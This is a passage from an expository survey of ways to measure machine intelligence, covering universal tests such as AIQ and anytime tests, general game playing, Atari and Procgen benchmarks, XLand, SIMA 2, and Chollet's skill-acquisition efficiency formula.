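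José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have emphasised the presence of other agents. Human intelligence evolved among other living things, while a short random program rarely contains anyone worth outwitting. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, describe their proposal, the *Darwin–Wallace distribution*, which works roughly like this:

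1. Draw an environment and several agents at random, with simple ones more likely.
2. Let the agents interact in the environment for a while.
3. Remove agents with a probability that depends on their past rewards, and replace them with draws from the previous generation's distribution. Occasionally replace the environment too.
4. Use the resulting mix of agents as the next generation, and repeat.

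Later generations should contain more capable agents, making the society more demanding. This avoids the circular problem of having to know how intelligent the opponents are to know how hard the test is. But the evolution appears to require too much computation to be practical. Its first generation also depends on two reference machines, one for environments and one for agents, and nobody has shown that later generations would be the same regardless of which machines are chosen. In practice, the proposal is to populate environments with existing programs whose intelligence earlier tests have estimated.

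Ben Goertzel's 2010 measure of intelligence averages how well an agent achieves its goals, using one distribution over environments and another over goals in those environments. The tester chooses both distributions, so an agent's intelligence is relative to a particular world and set of goals. Two testers can still disagree about the distributions, but they can see exactly where they differ. A suite of video games also involves such a choice, since its games usually get equal weight and every other environment gets none.

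### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness tested whether a fairly natural machine would give sensible results. Their *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ) estimates Υ from a random sample of programs.

A sample avoids the need to compute Kolmogorov complexity. Short programs turn up more often when a generator picks their bits at random, so the tester does not have to weight them again. An agent's estimated score is a plain average,

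Υ̂(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N,

where V₁ is the reward that agent π collects in one trial of the first program, and so on for N programs. This differs slightly from the original measure, because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas Legg and Hutter counted only the shortest. It saves a great deal of work. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

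For their reference machine, Legg and Veness adapted BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. These move a pointer along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number at the pointer, read, write, and start or end a loop. The test then runs as follows:

1. On each turn, the program receives the agent's latest action and a history of its earlier ones.
2. The program runs for at most 1,000 steps.
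3. The first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second becomes the observation.
4. The agent chooses its next action.

Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded any program that exceeded the computation limit for a turn, since it might never finish. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They also ran every program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

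They compared six kinds of agent. One acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three were versions of *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every combination of observation and action. After each turn, it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest future reward it now estimates. The simplest version, Q(0), updates only the estimate for the latest action. Q(λ) also updates estimates for earlier ones, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its learning rate automatically. The last agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and using it to simulate possible futures.

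In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from lowest score to highest: random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials the scores were lower, and only MC-AIXI changed rank, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Letting its model use more of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

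The results also stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the machine. They tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, made observations larger, swapped the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computing time. Agents did learn more slowly when there were more actions and observations.

This is encouraging, but all these machines were variants of BF. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had provided only one data point, though they took some hope from BF being the first machine they tried. A Lisp-like machine would have been a more severe test. For most of the agents, they also chose the settings that scored best on AIQ itself, so those agents were tuned to the test. And they compared agents that nearly everyone would rank in the same order, most of them closely related. The experiment therefore shows that the formula can give sensible rankings on an ordinary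 machine, but not that two ordinary machines would rank agents with very different strengths the same way.

Some of the problems in AIQ are non-trivial. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting, but a substantial share of all programs had twenty or more. Legg and Veness could not understand what many of the environments did once the programs reached about thirty symbols. Those environments are hard for people, but perhaps for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

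### The anytime test

AIQ needs thousands of environments and very long trials, which no person or animal would sit through. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted one test for people, animals and machines of any speed or ability. They called it an *anytime test* because the tester can stop at any moment and still get an estimate, which improves as the test goes on.

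With so few environments, each one has to be informative. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does can't help measure its ability. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore required *balanced* environments, in which a random agent scores zero on average on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score then means the agent did better than chance, which makes results from different environments easier to combine.

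They also required that the agent's actions keep affecting its rewards. This rules out environments in which one wrong move forfeits all future reward, including the traps that Leike and Hutter used against AIXI. It does not prevent Hibbard's trick, since a tester could still give half the weight to a single balanced environment. It also excludes permanent mistakes, which happen in real life and which a sensible agent avoids.

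The test adapts to the subject by setting the complexity of the next environment according to the previous ones and how well the subject did in them, much as some computerised exams follow a correct answer with a harder question. A capable subject therefore spends less time on trivial environments, and complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also included versions that take speed into account, which Legg and Hutter had deliberately left out. But adaptation requires a computable measure of complexity, and a subject may find a complex environment easy, so the test's estimate of the next environment's difficulty can be wrong.

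### People and Q-learning on the same test

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of this test on 20 people and on Q-learning. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The test did not adapt its difficulty or measure speed.

Each subject played in seven environments, which had three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved by repeating the same fixed sequence of actions from different starting cells. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see everyone's position but did not know which character was which, or that they followed a pattern. To do well, the subject had to work out where Good would go next and be there too. The smallest environment lasted 20 turns and the largest lasted 80, with 350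 turns across all seven.

People saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for the characters, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint. Q-learning received the same information as a description of what each cell contained.

| Subject | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference was not statistically significant overall and showed no sign of depending on the number of cells. People and Q-learning both did better than random play, which earns zero, and both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

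Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered Q-learning not very intelligent, and they did not conclude from their results that it was as intelligent as a university researcher. There was already overwhelming evidence that people can learn far more kinds of things, so a test of general intelligence that finds no large gap is probably measuring something else. They compared the result to the success of Sanghi and Dowe's program on IQ tests. A test may give reasonable results among people, or among machines, and still fail to place both on one scale.

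Some features of the experiment favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two settings and kept the best. The instructions given to people explained the rewards and the goal but not what Good and Evil did, so they had to work out how the exercises worked. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that most participants did not understand the exercises until about halfway through. They then found the patterns hard to memorise, and some said the colours had distracted them. But the test was supposed to measure, in part, the ability to discover how an environment works, and Q-learning also had to learn from its rewards which character to follow. A longer test might not have favoured people, since Q-learning needs many turns to learn well.

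Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the main fault might be in the weights. A distribution that favours short programs produces mostly simple patterns, and they argued that it prevents rich interaction even in complex environments. They wanted more weight on environments where subjects can build on what they have already learned or deal with others who react to them. People learn a lot in both ways, but neither way of learning would have helped much in this test.

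Legg and Veness attributed the result to this particular test. Its environments came from small networks of cells with simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people, whereas AIQ's came from random programs on a universal machine. This is a fair defence of Υ, and the result is strong evidence against the simplified test but only weak evidence against the formula. The defence is incomplete, though, because short random programs also produce many simple patterns. Legg and Veness tested no people, so AIQ might have produced the same tie.

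Adding other programs to an environment can make it harder without requiring any social skill. In another experiment in the thesis, Insa Cabrera put several programs into the same environment without making them share rewards. Q-learning did worse because its table needed separate entries for every arrangement of the other programs, even though their positions didn't affect the rewards it could get.

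### Prediction instead of reward

Chen, who re-examined universal definitions of intelligence in 2026, doubts that rewards allow a fair comparison between people and machines at all. In a puzzle game, a machine may pursue only the score, while a person may give up points to enjoy the game more. This difference could distort many comparisons, but it probably does not explain the tie with Q-learning, since most participants said they found the test motivating.

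Chen also thinks that definitions based on success in many environments are too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, and jumping spiders vary their hunting movements to suit their prey, but few people call either very intelligent. This objection works against a loose definition of intelligence as adaptation, but it is weaker against Υ, because surviving extreme cold would not help a tardigrade learn the rules of an unfamiliar computer program. Chen also objects that measuring reward favours greedy agents, but this applies only if the tester looks at each reward separately, and Υ adds them all up.

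Chen's own proposal, the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. Chen calls the second ability "gainability". It addresses a weakness in definitions based on prediction alone, which do not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. For example, someone who always knows when it will rain but never takes an umbrella predicts well without benefiting.

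The proposal has some advantages for comparing people with machines. A tester can often check a prediction without knowing how much the subject cares about a reward, and can tell whether the subject predicted badly or predicted well but used the prediction badly. In the experiment with Good and Evil, a tester could have asked subjects where Good would go next and compared their answers with their moves. But measuring the benefit brings back Chen's own question about rewards, because people and machines may not value the same outcomes.

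Chen's definition does not determine which futures a subject should predict or how much weight each should get, so the tester has to decide. In the four-bit example, which was also a test of prediction, every learner scored the same when all sequences counted equally. If a tester gives more weight to weather than to share prices, a good meteorologist will look more intelligent than a good trader.

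## Playing many games and playing unseen games

A game-playing program can be general in two senses. It may play many games well after training on each of them, or it may play well in a game it has never encountered. Both abilities are broader than Deep Blue's, but only the second shows that a system can cope with an *unseen environment*, one that neither it nor its developers encountered before the test. A program can have the first ability without the second, though it is easy to mistake success at the first for success at the second. Researchers have tested for both since at least 2005.

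### Games as a sample of environments

Most environments in the universal tests were short random programs that nobody would choose to spend time on. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggested sampling games instead. A game comes with a score, which can serve as the reward. Designers make games for people to learn, so even a weak player can usually make some progress. Games also take little computation to run and vary widely. Poker players must guess at hidden cards, while players of a shooting game must interpret a moving three-dimensional picture.

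Their proposed test adapts Legg and Hutter's measure:

1. The tester chooses a *game description language*, a notation from which a computer can build a playable game.
2. The tester draws games at random. A game is less likely to come up if its description is long or if it takes a lot of computing to run.
3. The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game. It practises for as long as it likes, and then declares irreversibly that it is ready.
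4. Only rewards after that declaration count, and the agent's score is its average over all the games.

The third step lets evaluators compare agents that learn with agents that only reason, since a reasoner can skip the practice. It also avoids scoring improvement directly, which an agent could exploit by playing badly on purpose at first.

The description language replaces the reference machine, and the choice of language matters just as much. Schaul and colleagues mention that the rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in a language developed at Stanford but six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. A test that favours short descriptions would therefore almost never draw tic-tac-toe if it used the Stanford language, but might draw it often if it used Ludi.

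They also answered the objection that most random games would be pointless. Every agent will fail at the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent will master the trivial ones, they replied, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games. They are right about the ranking, but a tester may have to run a great many games to find enough interesting ones. Most researchers have avoided this problem by using games that people had already designed.

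Opponents again make difficulty hard to measure. Schaul and colleagues would count a fixed opponent's program as part of the game, which makes chess against Deep Blue more complex than chess against a player that moves at random. This complexity is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a long program can also play badly.

### Learning the rules at the start of play

One competition, in *general game playing*, had already been testing programs on unseen games since 2005. A program does not know which game it will play until the match begins, when it receives the rules as statements in formal logic, for example that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The program has limited time to study the rules and to make each move, and nobody can intervene once play starts.

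*The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) reviews the competition's first eight years. The organisers often chose variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. As with McCarthy's wide chessboard, a person who knows the ordinary game can start playing these variants immediately.

The first programs relied on rules of thumb that might apply to any game, such as keeping many moves available and leaving the opponent few. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, used the time before play to estimate how much each rule mattered in the game at hand. This method failed badly in the 2006 final, which was a form of checkers with compulsory captures. Cluneplayer gave heavy weight to limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do that was to give away its own pieces, which the opponent then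 had to capture.

*Monte Carlo tree search* brought the largest improvement. The program plays out many partly random games from the current position, averages the results for each possible move, and simulates the most promising moves more often. It doesn't need to be told what a good position looks like, because it judges positions by how the simulated games end. CadiaPlayer won the competition with this method in 2007, 2008 and 2012. The organisers also held demonstration matches against a human player, who won the first and lost all the others up to 2012.

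These programs played games that were new to them, and their programmers could not build in advice from books as Deep Blue's programmers had. But all the games had a finite number of positions and, in the standard competition, rules that every player knew in full. Schaul and colleagues objected that giving a program the rules tests reasoning more than learning. A program with complete rules can simulate the game as often as time allows, whereas in most real situations a newcomer has to find out what its actions do.

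Genesereth and Björnsson described harder versions of the task. In the hardest, which they called "really general game playing", a player gets sensors, controls and a meter that shows how well it is doing, and knows nothing else about the world. A group based mainly at the University of Alberta had released something quite similar the year before, though Genesereth and Björnsson thought researchers were unlikely to work on it soon.

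### From five Atari games to fifty-seven

The Alberta group's platform, the Arcade Learning Environment, connects a learning program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image and can make any of 18 joystick movements. Its reward is the change in the game's score. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted games that were varied, interesting and written by people with no stake in the research. They said that tests based on random programs needed much more work before they could be as practical.

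"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" tuned its methods on five games and tested them on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 that met a few practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode and a Wikipedia page. Random selection makes the 50 games a fair sample of the eligible Atari games, but not of all the tasks that call for intelligence.

The division was immediately useful because it showed that one method, which tried to identify the objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning and much worse on the rest. Even the best early learning methods needed much improvement. In *Tennis*, for instance, no learning program scored better than one that did nothing, which avoided losing points because it never served.

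The 50 test games were unseen only in the sense that the researchers had not adjusted their methods to them. Each program still played 5,000 practice rounds of a test game before its score counted. With rounds of up to five minutes, that could take 17 days of continuous play. The experiment therefore tested whether a learning method worked on new games, not whether a trained player could transfer what it had learned from one game to another.

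The same is true of the result that made the suite famous. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network that estimates future rewards from the picture on the screen. DQN stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, and its performance dropped severely when DeepMind switched off this sampling. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

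DeepMind used the same network design and settings for DQN in all 49 games, which was a considerable achievement. But it trained a new network from scratch for each game, as it later did with AlphaZero, so DQN was a general learning method whose trained networks each specialized in one game.

Some games remained too hard for programs to play well for another five years. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that learns only from its score has nothing to learn from until then. In *Skiing*, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run, and the program has to work out which of its actions caused it.

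*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) solved both problems well enough to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games then in standard use. Its agent gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 ways of playing at once, which range from very exploratory to purely score-seeking and differ in how far ahead they look. A controller tracks which one is earning the most points in the current game and uses it more often.

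Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A later agent, MEME, learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME averaged about 41,000 points on *Alien* after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had reached only 3,100 after a billion. But MEME, like Agent57, still learned each game by playing it.

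Meanwhile, researchers had become less careful about separating the games they tuned their programs on from the games they tested them on. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some groups adjusted their settings on the entire suite and others adjusted them separately for each game. They also pointed out that the original console had no source of randomness, so the same sequence of joystick movements always produces the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence without learning to respond to what happens. Their new version of the platform sometimes repeats the previous movement instead of making the one the program chose, which makes a memorised sequence unreliable.

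### How averages mislead

Atari scores are hard to combine because a good score is 20 points in one game and hundreds of thousands in another. Researchers usually convert them to a *human-normalised score*,

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

where the random score comes from a program that presses buttons at random. An agent gets 0% if it does no better than that program and 100% if it matches the human.

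Suppose an agent scores 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 2,000% of a human's score on five games. Its mean is 428%, even though it did worse than the human on four of the five. Its median, the middle score, is 40%, which gives a much better idea of how it usually does. An agent that scored 110% on every game would have a lower mean than the first agent, even though it beat the human every time.

Very high percentages are common because some games let a player collect points almost indefinitely. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, scored 27,469% in *Beam Rider*, which alone added 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. Other games have a maximum score, such as *Skiing*, where a perfect run is worth only about 108% and would add about 2 percentage points to the mean.

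The median also has a weakness, because it does not change however badly an agent does in its worst games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a capped mean, which counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below zero as zero. On this measure, the agent in the example gets 48% and the steadier agent gets 100%. The table gives their figures for Agent57, MuZero and R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent.

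| | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Games above the human benchmark | 57 | 52 | 51 |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but the lowest capped mean. Its 5th percentile score across games is almost zero because it learned nothing in games such as *Venture*. Agent57 is the better choice for anyone who needs an agent that is reliable in all 57 games, although the mean and median alone would favor MuZero.

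The 100% mark also depends on whose scores define it. Bellemare and colleagues compared their programs with a beginner who had never played Atari games, whereas DeepMind used a professional tester. Even the tester's scores may be well below what people can achieve. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that programs were still far from optimal play in some games. A program described as above human level on Atari has beaten one set of human scores, after far more practice than any person has had.

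### New levels of a familiar game

A person who has finished ten levels of a platform game can usually make a decent attempt at the eleventh. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) tested whether programs can do the same. The researchers wrote CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A computer generates the levels, so the researchers could train a program on one set and test it on new ones.

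Researchers trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, giving each the same total amount of play. With fewer than 4,000 levels, a standard network did substantially worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best results came from a program that played a new level every time, about 2 million in all. A larger network did better on new levels, whatever the size of the training set.

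Success on new CoinRun levels still doesn't show that a program has learned to look for coins. The coin is always at the far right, so a program that has only learned to run to the right would do just as well. A tester would have to put the coin somewhere else to find out which the program had learned.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. In almost all of them, programs trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The suite also avoids much of the problem with averaging Atari scores, because its designers gave the games similar difficulty and put every score on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

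In one experiment, the researchers imitated the way programs train on Atari. Each program played the levels in a fixed order and had to finish one before starting the next. Programs became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the programs had learned almost nothing that applied to the game as a whole.

This shows that a program's score can rise on a fixed sequence of levels even if it learns very little, and that nobody can rule this out without testing the program on new levels. It does not prove that DQN or Agent57 had memorised their games, since the programs and the games were different. Procgen tests programs on new levels, but its standard procedure still trains a separate program for each game, so a program that can handle every possible maze may be unable to play a game about spaceships.

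### New games in a familiar world

DeepMind tried to get past this limit by generating the games as well as the levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world with ramps, walls and movable objects. Goals in XLand are built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow one or seeing an opponent. These relations can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" to make an enormous number of games. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen.

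Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on about 700,000 games. The training process kept changing which games it offered to suit what the agent could currently learn. They judged the agent by percentiles of its scores across many tasks rather than by an average, because gains in its best games can raise an average even while it fails at others.

The XLand agent was tested on games it had never trained on, including every version of Capture the Flag. In XLand's version, a player has to bring its own cube and its opponent's cube to its base. The agent played it well without any practice. It also scored some reward in every test task that people could solve, though this only required its goal to hold for one of a round's 900 steps.

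This is real transfer to unseen games, and it goes further than Procgen's. But the agent received a description of its goal at the start, much as the programs in general game playing received the rules. Much also stayed the same between training and testing, including the controls, physics, kinds of object and relations used to build the goals, so Capture the Flag was a new combination of familiar parts. Cobbe and colleagues had made the same point about two earlier suites, where shared physics made generalisation much more plausible.

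In 2023 DeepMind followed this with an adaptive agent in a larger version of XLand, where objects could change into other objects when they touched. The agent was not always told these rules, so it had to discover some of them itself. It got several attempts at each new task and could use what it learned in one attempt in the next. On tasks it had never trained on, it improved about as quickly as people did. This is closer to how a person learns an unfamiliar game, though the agent had first played an immense number of tasks in the same world.

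### One network across separate games

Games by different developers have much less in common than XLand's games do. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, showed that a single network could handle many of them, along with other kinds of task. It played Atari games, captioned pictures and stacked blocks with a robot arm without being retrained in between, whereas DQN had to be retrained for each game. Gato learned its roughly 600 tasks by imitating recorded examples, mostly produced by specialist programs. It is weak evidence of transfer to new tasks. DeepMind tested it on a few tasks left out of its training, but only after giving it extra examples of each. Its earlier training helped with some of them but was little or no help with the Atari game *Boxing*.

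SIMA 2 is a better test because its developers held whole games out of training. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the Gemini language model to play three-dimensional games with a simulated keyboard and mouse. It receives only what a human player would see on the screen, plus a user's instructions in ordinary language. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Goat Simulator 3* and *Valheim*.

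The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in two ways. In the games from training, the agent started from saved positions it had not seen, but the menus, maps and items were familiar. The other tests used two games that were absent from the gameplay recordings: *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village, and *Minecraft*, where the agent got 50 tasks such as mining and fighting. SIMA 2 did better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, in both.

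Neither game was completely new to SIMA 2. The web is full of writing and pictures about *Minecraft*, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to see whether Gemini's knowledge of the game would help. *ASKA* is the stronger test because it became available only in June 2024, so Gemini is much less likely to have been trained on text about it. But it shares gathering, crafting, building and combat with the training games, one of which, *Valheim*, is also a survival game about Vikings. SIMA 2's results therefore show transfer to an unseen game of a familiar type. They are weaker evidence of whether it could work out the goals of an unfamiliar kind of game, because its instructions told it what to do.

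SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another judges how well it does, and SIMA 2 then trains on the results. The game is no longer unseen after this practice, so testers have to keep the scores from before it separate from those after it.

### Language models as players

General language models now play games that nobody trained them specifically to play. In 2025, Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game that takes a person many hours. It played through a *harness*, software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Harnesses differ in how much they help, so a result depends on both the model and its harness. Some harnesses give the model information from the game's memory as well as the picture, which the SIMA Team avoided.

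Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science contests, opened its Game Arena the same year to compare language models by having them play each other. It began with chess, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of the first tournament. Unlike Deep Blue, these models can do much besides play chess. But chess and *Pokémon* are far from unseen, because the web contains millions of recorded chess games and complete guides to *Pokémon*. A model trained on them resembles a player who has studied but never practised. Turning that knowledge into play takes some ability, but it is no evidence of how well the model would play a game that nobody had written about.

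Controlling a body looks harder, because people rarely write down how they move. The SIMA Team noted in 2025 that language models were poor at physical skills because they had not been trained by taking actions and observing the consequences. The models have improved since then.

Suppose a general-purpose language model controls a simulated humanoid and succeeds in most of its attempts at a set of tasks. That success would be hard to explain as recall of written guides. But simulated robots are common in AI research, so the model might have been trained on similar environments, and testers would need to know its training data to judge whether it had transferred its abilities to an unseen one. Testers can avoid this question only by building environments that did not exist when the model was trained, as the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games without instructions, set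 out to do.

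## Skill and the efficiency of learning new skills

Agent57 beat the human benchmark at *Skiing* only after about 41 years of continuous play. A human-normalised score doesn't count that practice, so a person who reached the same result in a week would get the same score. To account for practice, Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence be defined as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to its *priors* (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience.

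### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like through either priors or data. Deep Blue's engineers relied mostly on priors. To show that data also works, he describes a program that only stores situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored situation, much like the simple digit reader that was right 95% of the time on MNIST. A developer who can generate unlimited gameplay data can make this program as good as they like at any video game. But its way of judging similarity never improves, so the added data leaves it no better prepared for a situation unlike those it has stored.

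OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the team game *Dota 2*, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

The argument is strongest for games, where generating more data takes little besides computing time. Chollet himself cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were too few to teach a neural network to drive from examples alone. High skill at a task with scarce data is better evidence of efficient learning, unless the developers made up for the shortage with built-in knowledge.

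### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes four degrees of generalisation.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with nothing uncertain in them | A tic-tac-toe program that searches every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one area of activity | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
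| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

New levels of CoinRun test local generalisation, since the same generator produces both the practice and test levels. *ASKA*, a game missing from SIMA 2's gameplay recordings, comes closer to a test of broad generalisation. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. That view is hard to defend for the language models of 2026, but the degrees of generalisation have no sharp boundaries, and people can disagree about whether a task is really new.

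A task can be new to a system without being new to its developers. Sanghi and Dowe's program had no stored answers to the IQ questions it was given, but its programmers knew what such questions look like and wrote routines for them. Chollet calls success in cases that are new to the system *system-centric generalisation*. *Developer-aware generalisation* requires that the case be new to the developers as well, in effect treating them as part of the system. Suites such as GLUE, however large, cannot test for it, because developers know every task in advance and can prepare for each one.

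### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it learns. The learner studies a task and produces a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for doing that task. AlphaZero's training algorithm is a learner in this sense, and the chess network that came out of it is a skill program. The formula scores the learner:

I = average over the tasks in a scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The *scope* is the set of tasks the tester cares about. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

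The other three terms are the generalisation difficulty GD, the priors P and the experience E. Chollet defines them with Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) its length. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use x for free. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S),

E = Σ [H(S | state) − H(S | state, data)] / H(S),

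GD = H(S | start, R) / H(S),

where "start" is the learner before training, "state" is the learner at a given step of training, "data" is what it receives at that step, and R is the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training examples.

P is the fraction of the solution that the learner has before training. E is the relevant information it receives during training, counting only what is new to it at the time. GD is the fraction of the solution that neither the learner's starting knowledge nor the simplest rule that fits the training examples can supply.

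Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In the training data, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but the test point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the shortest rule that fits the training data fails on the test point.

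Now suppose that two learners reach the same skill at a card game from the same 100 lessons. They start with the same knowledge, but the quick one has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons and the slow one needs all 100. A third system reaches the same skill because its developers built in nearly everything. With ω × θ set to 1 and success certain, their scores might look like this:

| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
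|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The quick learner's last 90 lessons add nothing to its E because they contain nothing new to it. The pre-programmed system's built-in knowledge raises P and also limits GD, which cannot exceed 1 − P.

Chollet's formula gives no credit for solving problems where the simplest rule that fits the examples is also the right one. In the series 2, 4, 6, 8, for instance, "add two" fits the given numbers and also produces the answer, 10, so the generalisation difficulty is zero. Chollet admits that this may seem counter-intuitive, but replies that a task requires no adaptation if the simplest past solution keeps working. That is a reasonable use of the word "adaptation", but *finding* the simplest rule can be very hard, and Legg and Hutter considered it central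 to intelligence. Chollet's formula leaves out this work because it measures only the information in a solution.

### What Chollet takes from Legg and Hutter

Chollet starts from Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence, which he reads as combining skill ("achieve goals") with adaptability ("a wide range of environments"). He thinks AI researchers have mostly measured skill and neglected adaptability. He also uses Kolmogorov complexity, as they do, but to measure what a learner knows instead of how much weight to give an environment.

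Chollet's formula handles a huge lookup table better than Legg and Hutter's does. A learner that starts with the whole solution has priors (P) of about 1 and a generalization difficulty (GD) of about 0, so it scores close to zero. This agrees with Block's view that the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

Chollet would measure AI over the range of tasks that matter to people, and compare it with people, rather than put all possible agents on a single absolute scale. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, none of which shaped human evolution, but no human body is fit for the atmosphere of Jupiter. Human thinking seems to him specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest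 point. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

These examples show that human intelligence is not universal, but they don't rule out a universal scale, which could give people a middling score. Hibbard's result about reference machines supports Chollet's conclusion better. If somebody has to choose the weights anyway, it is more honest to choose them openly, as Chollet does with ω.

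### Problems with measuring it

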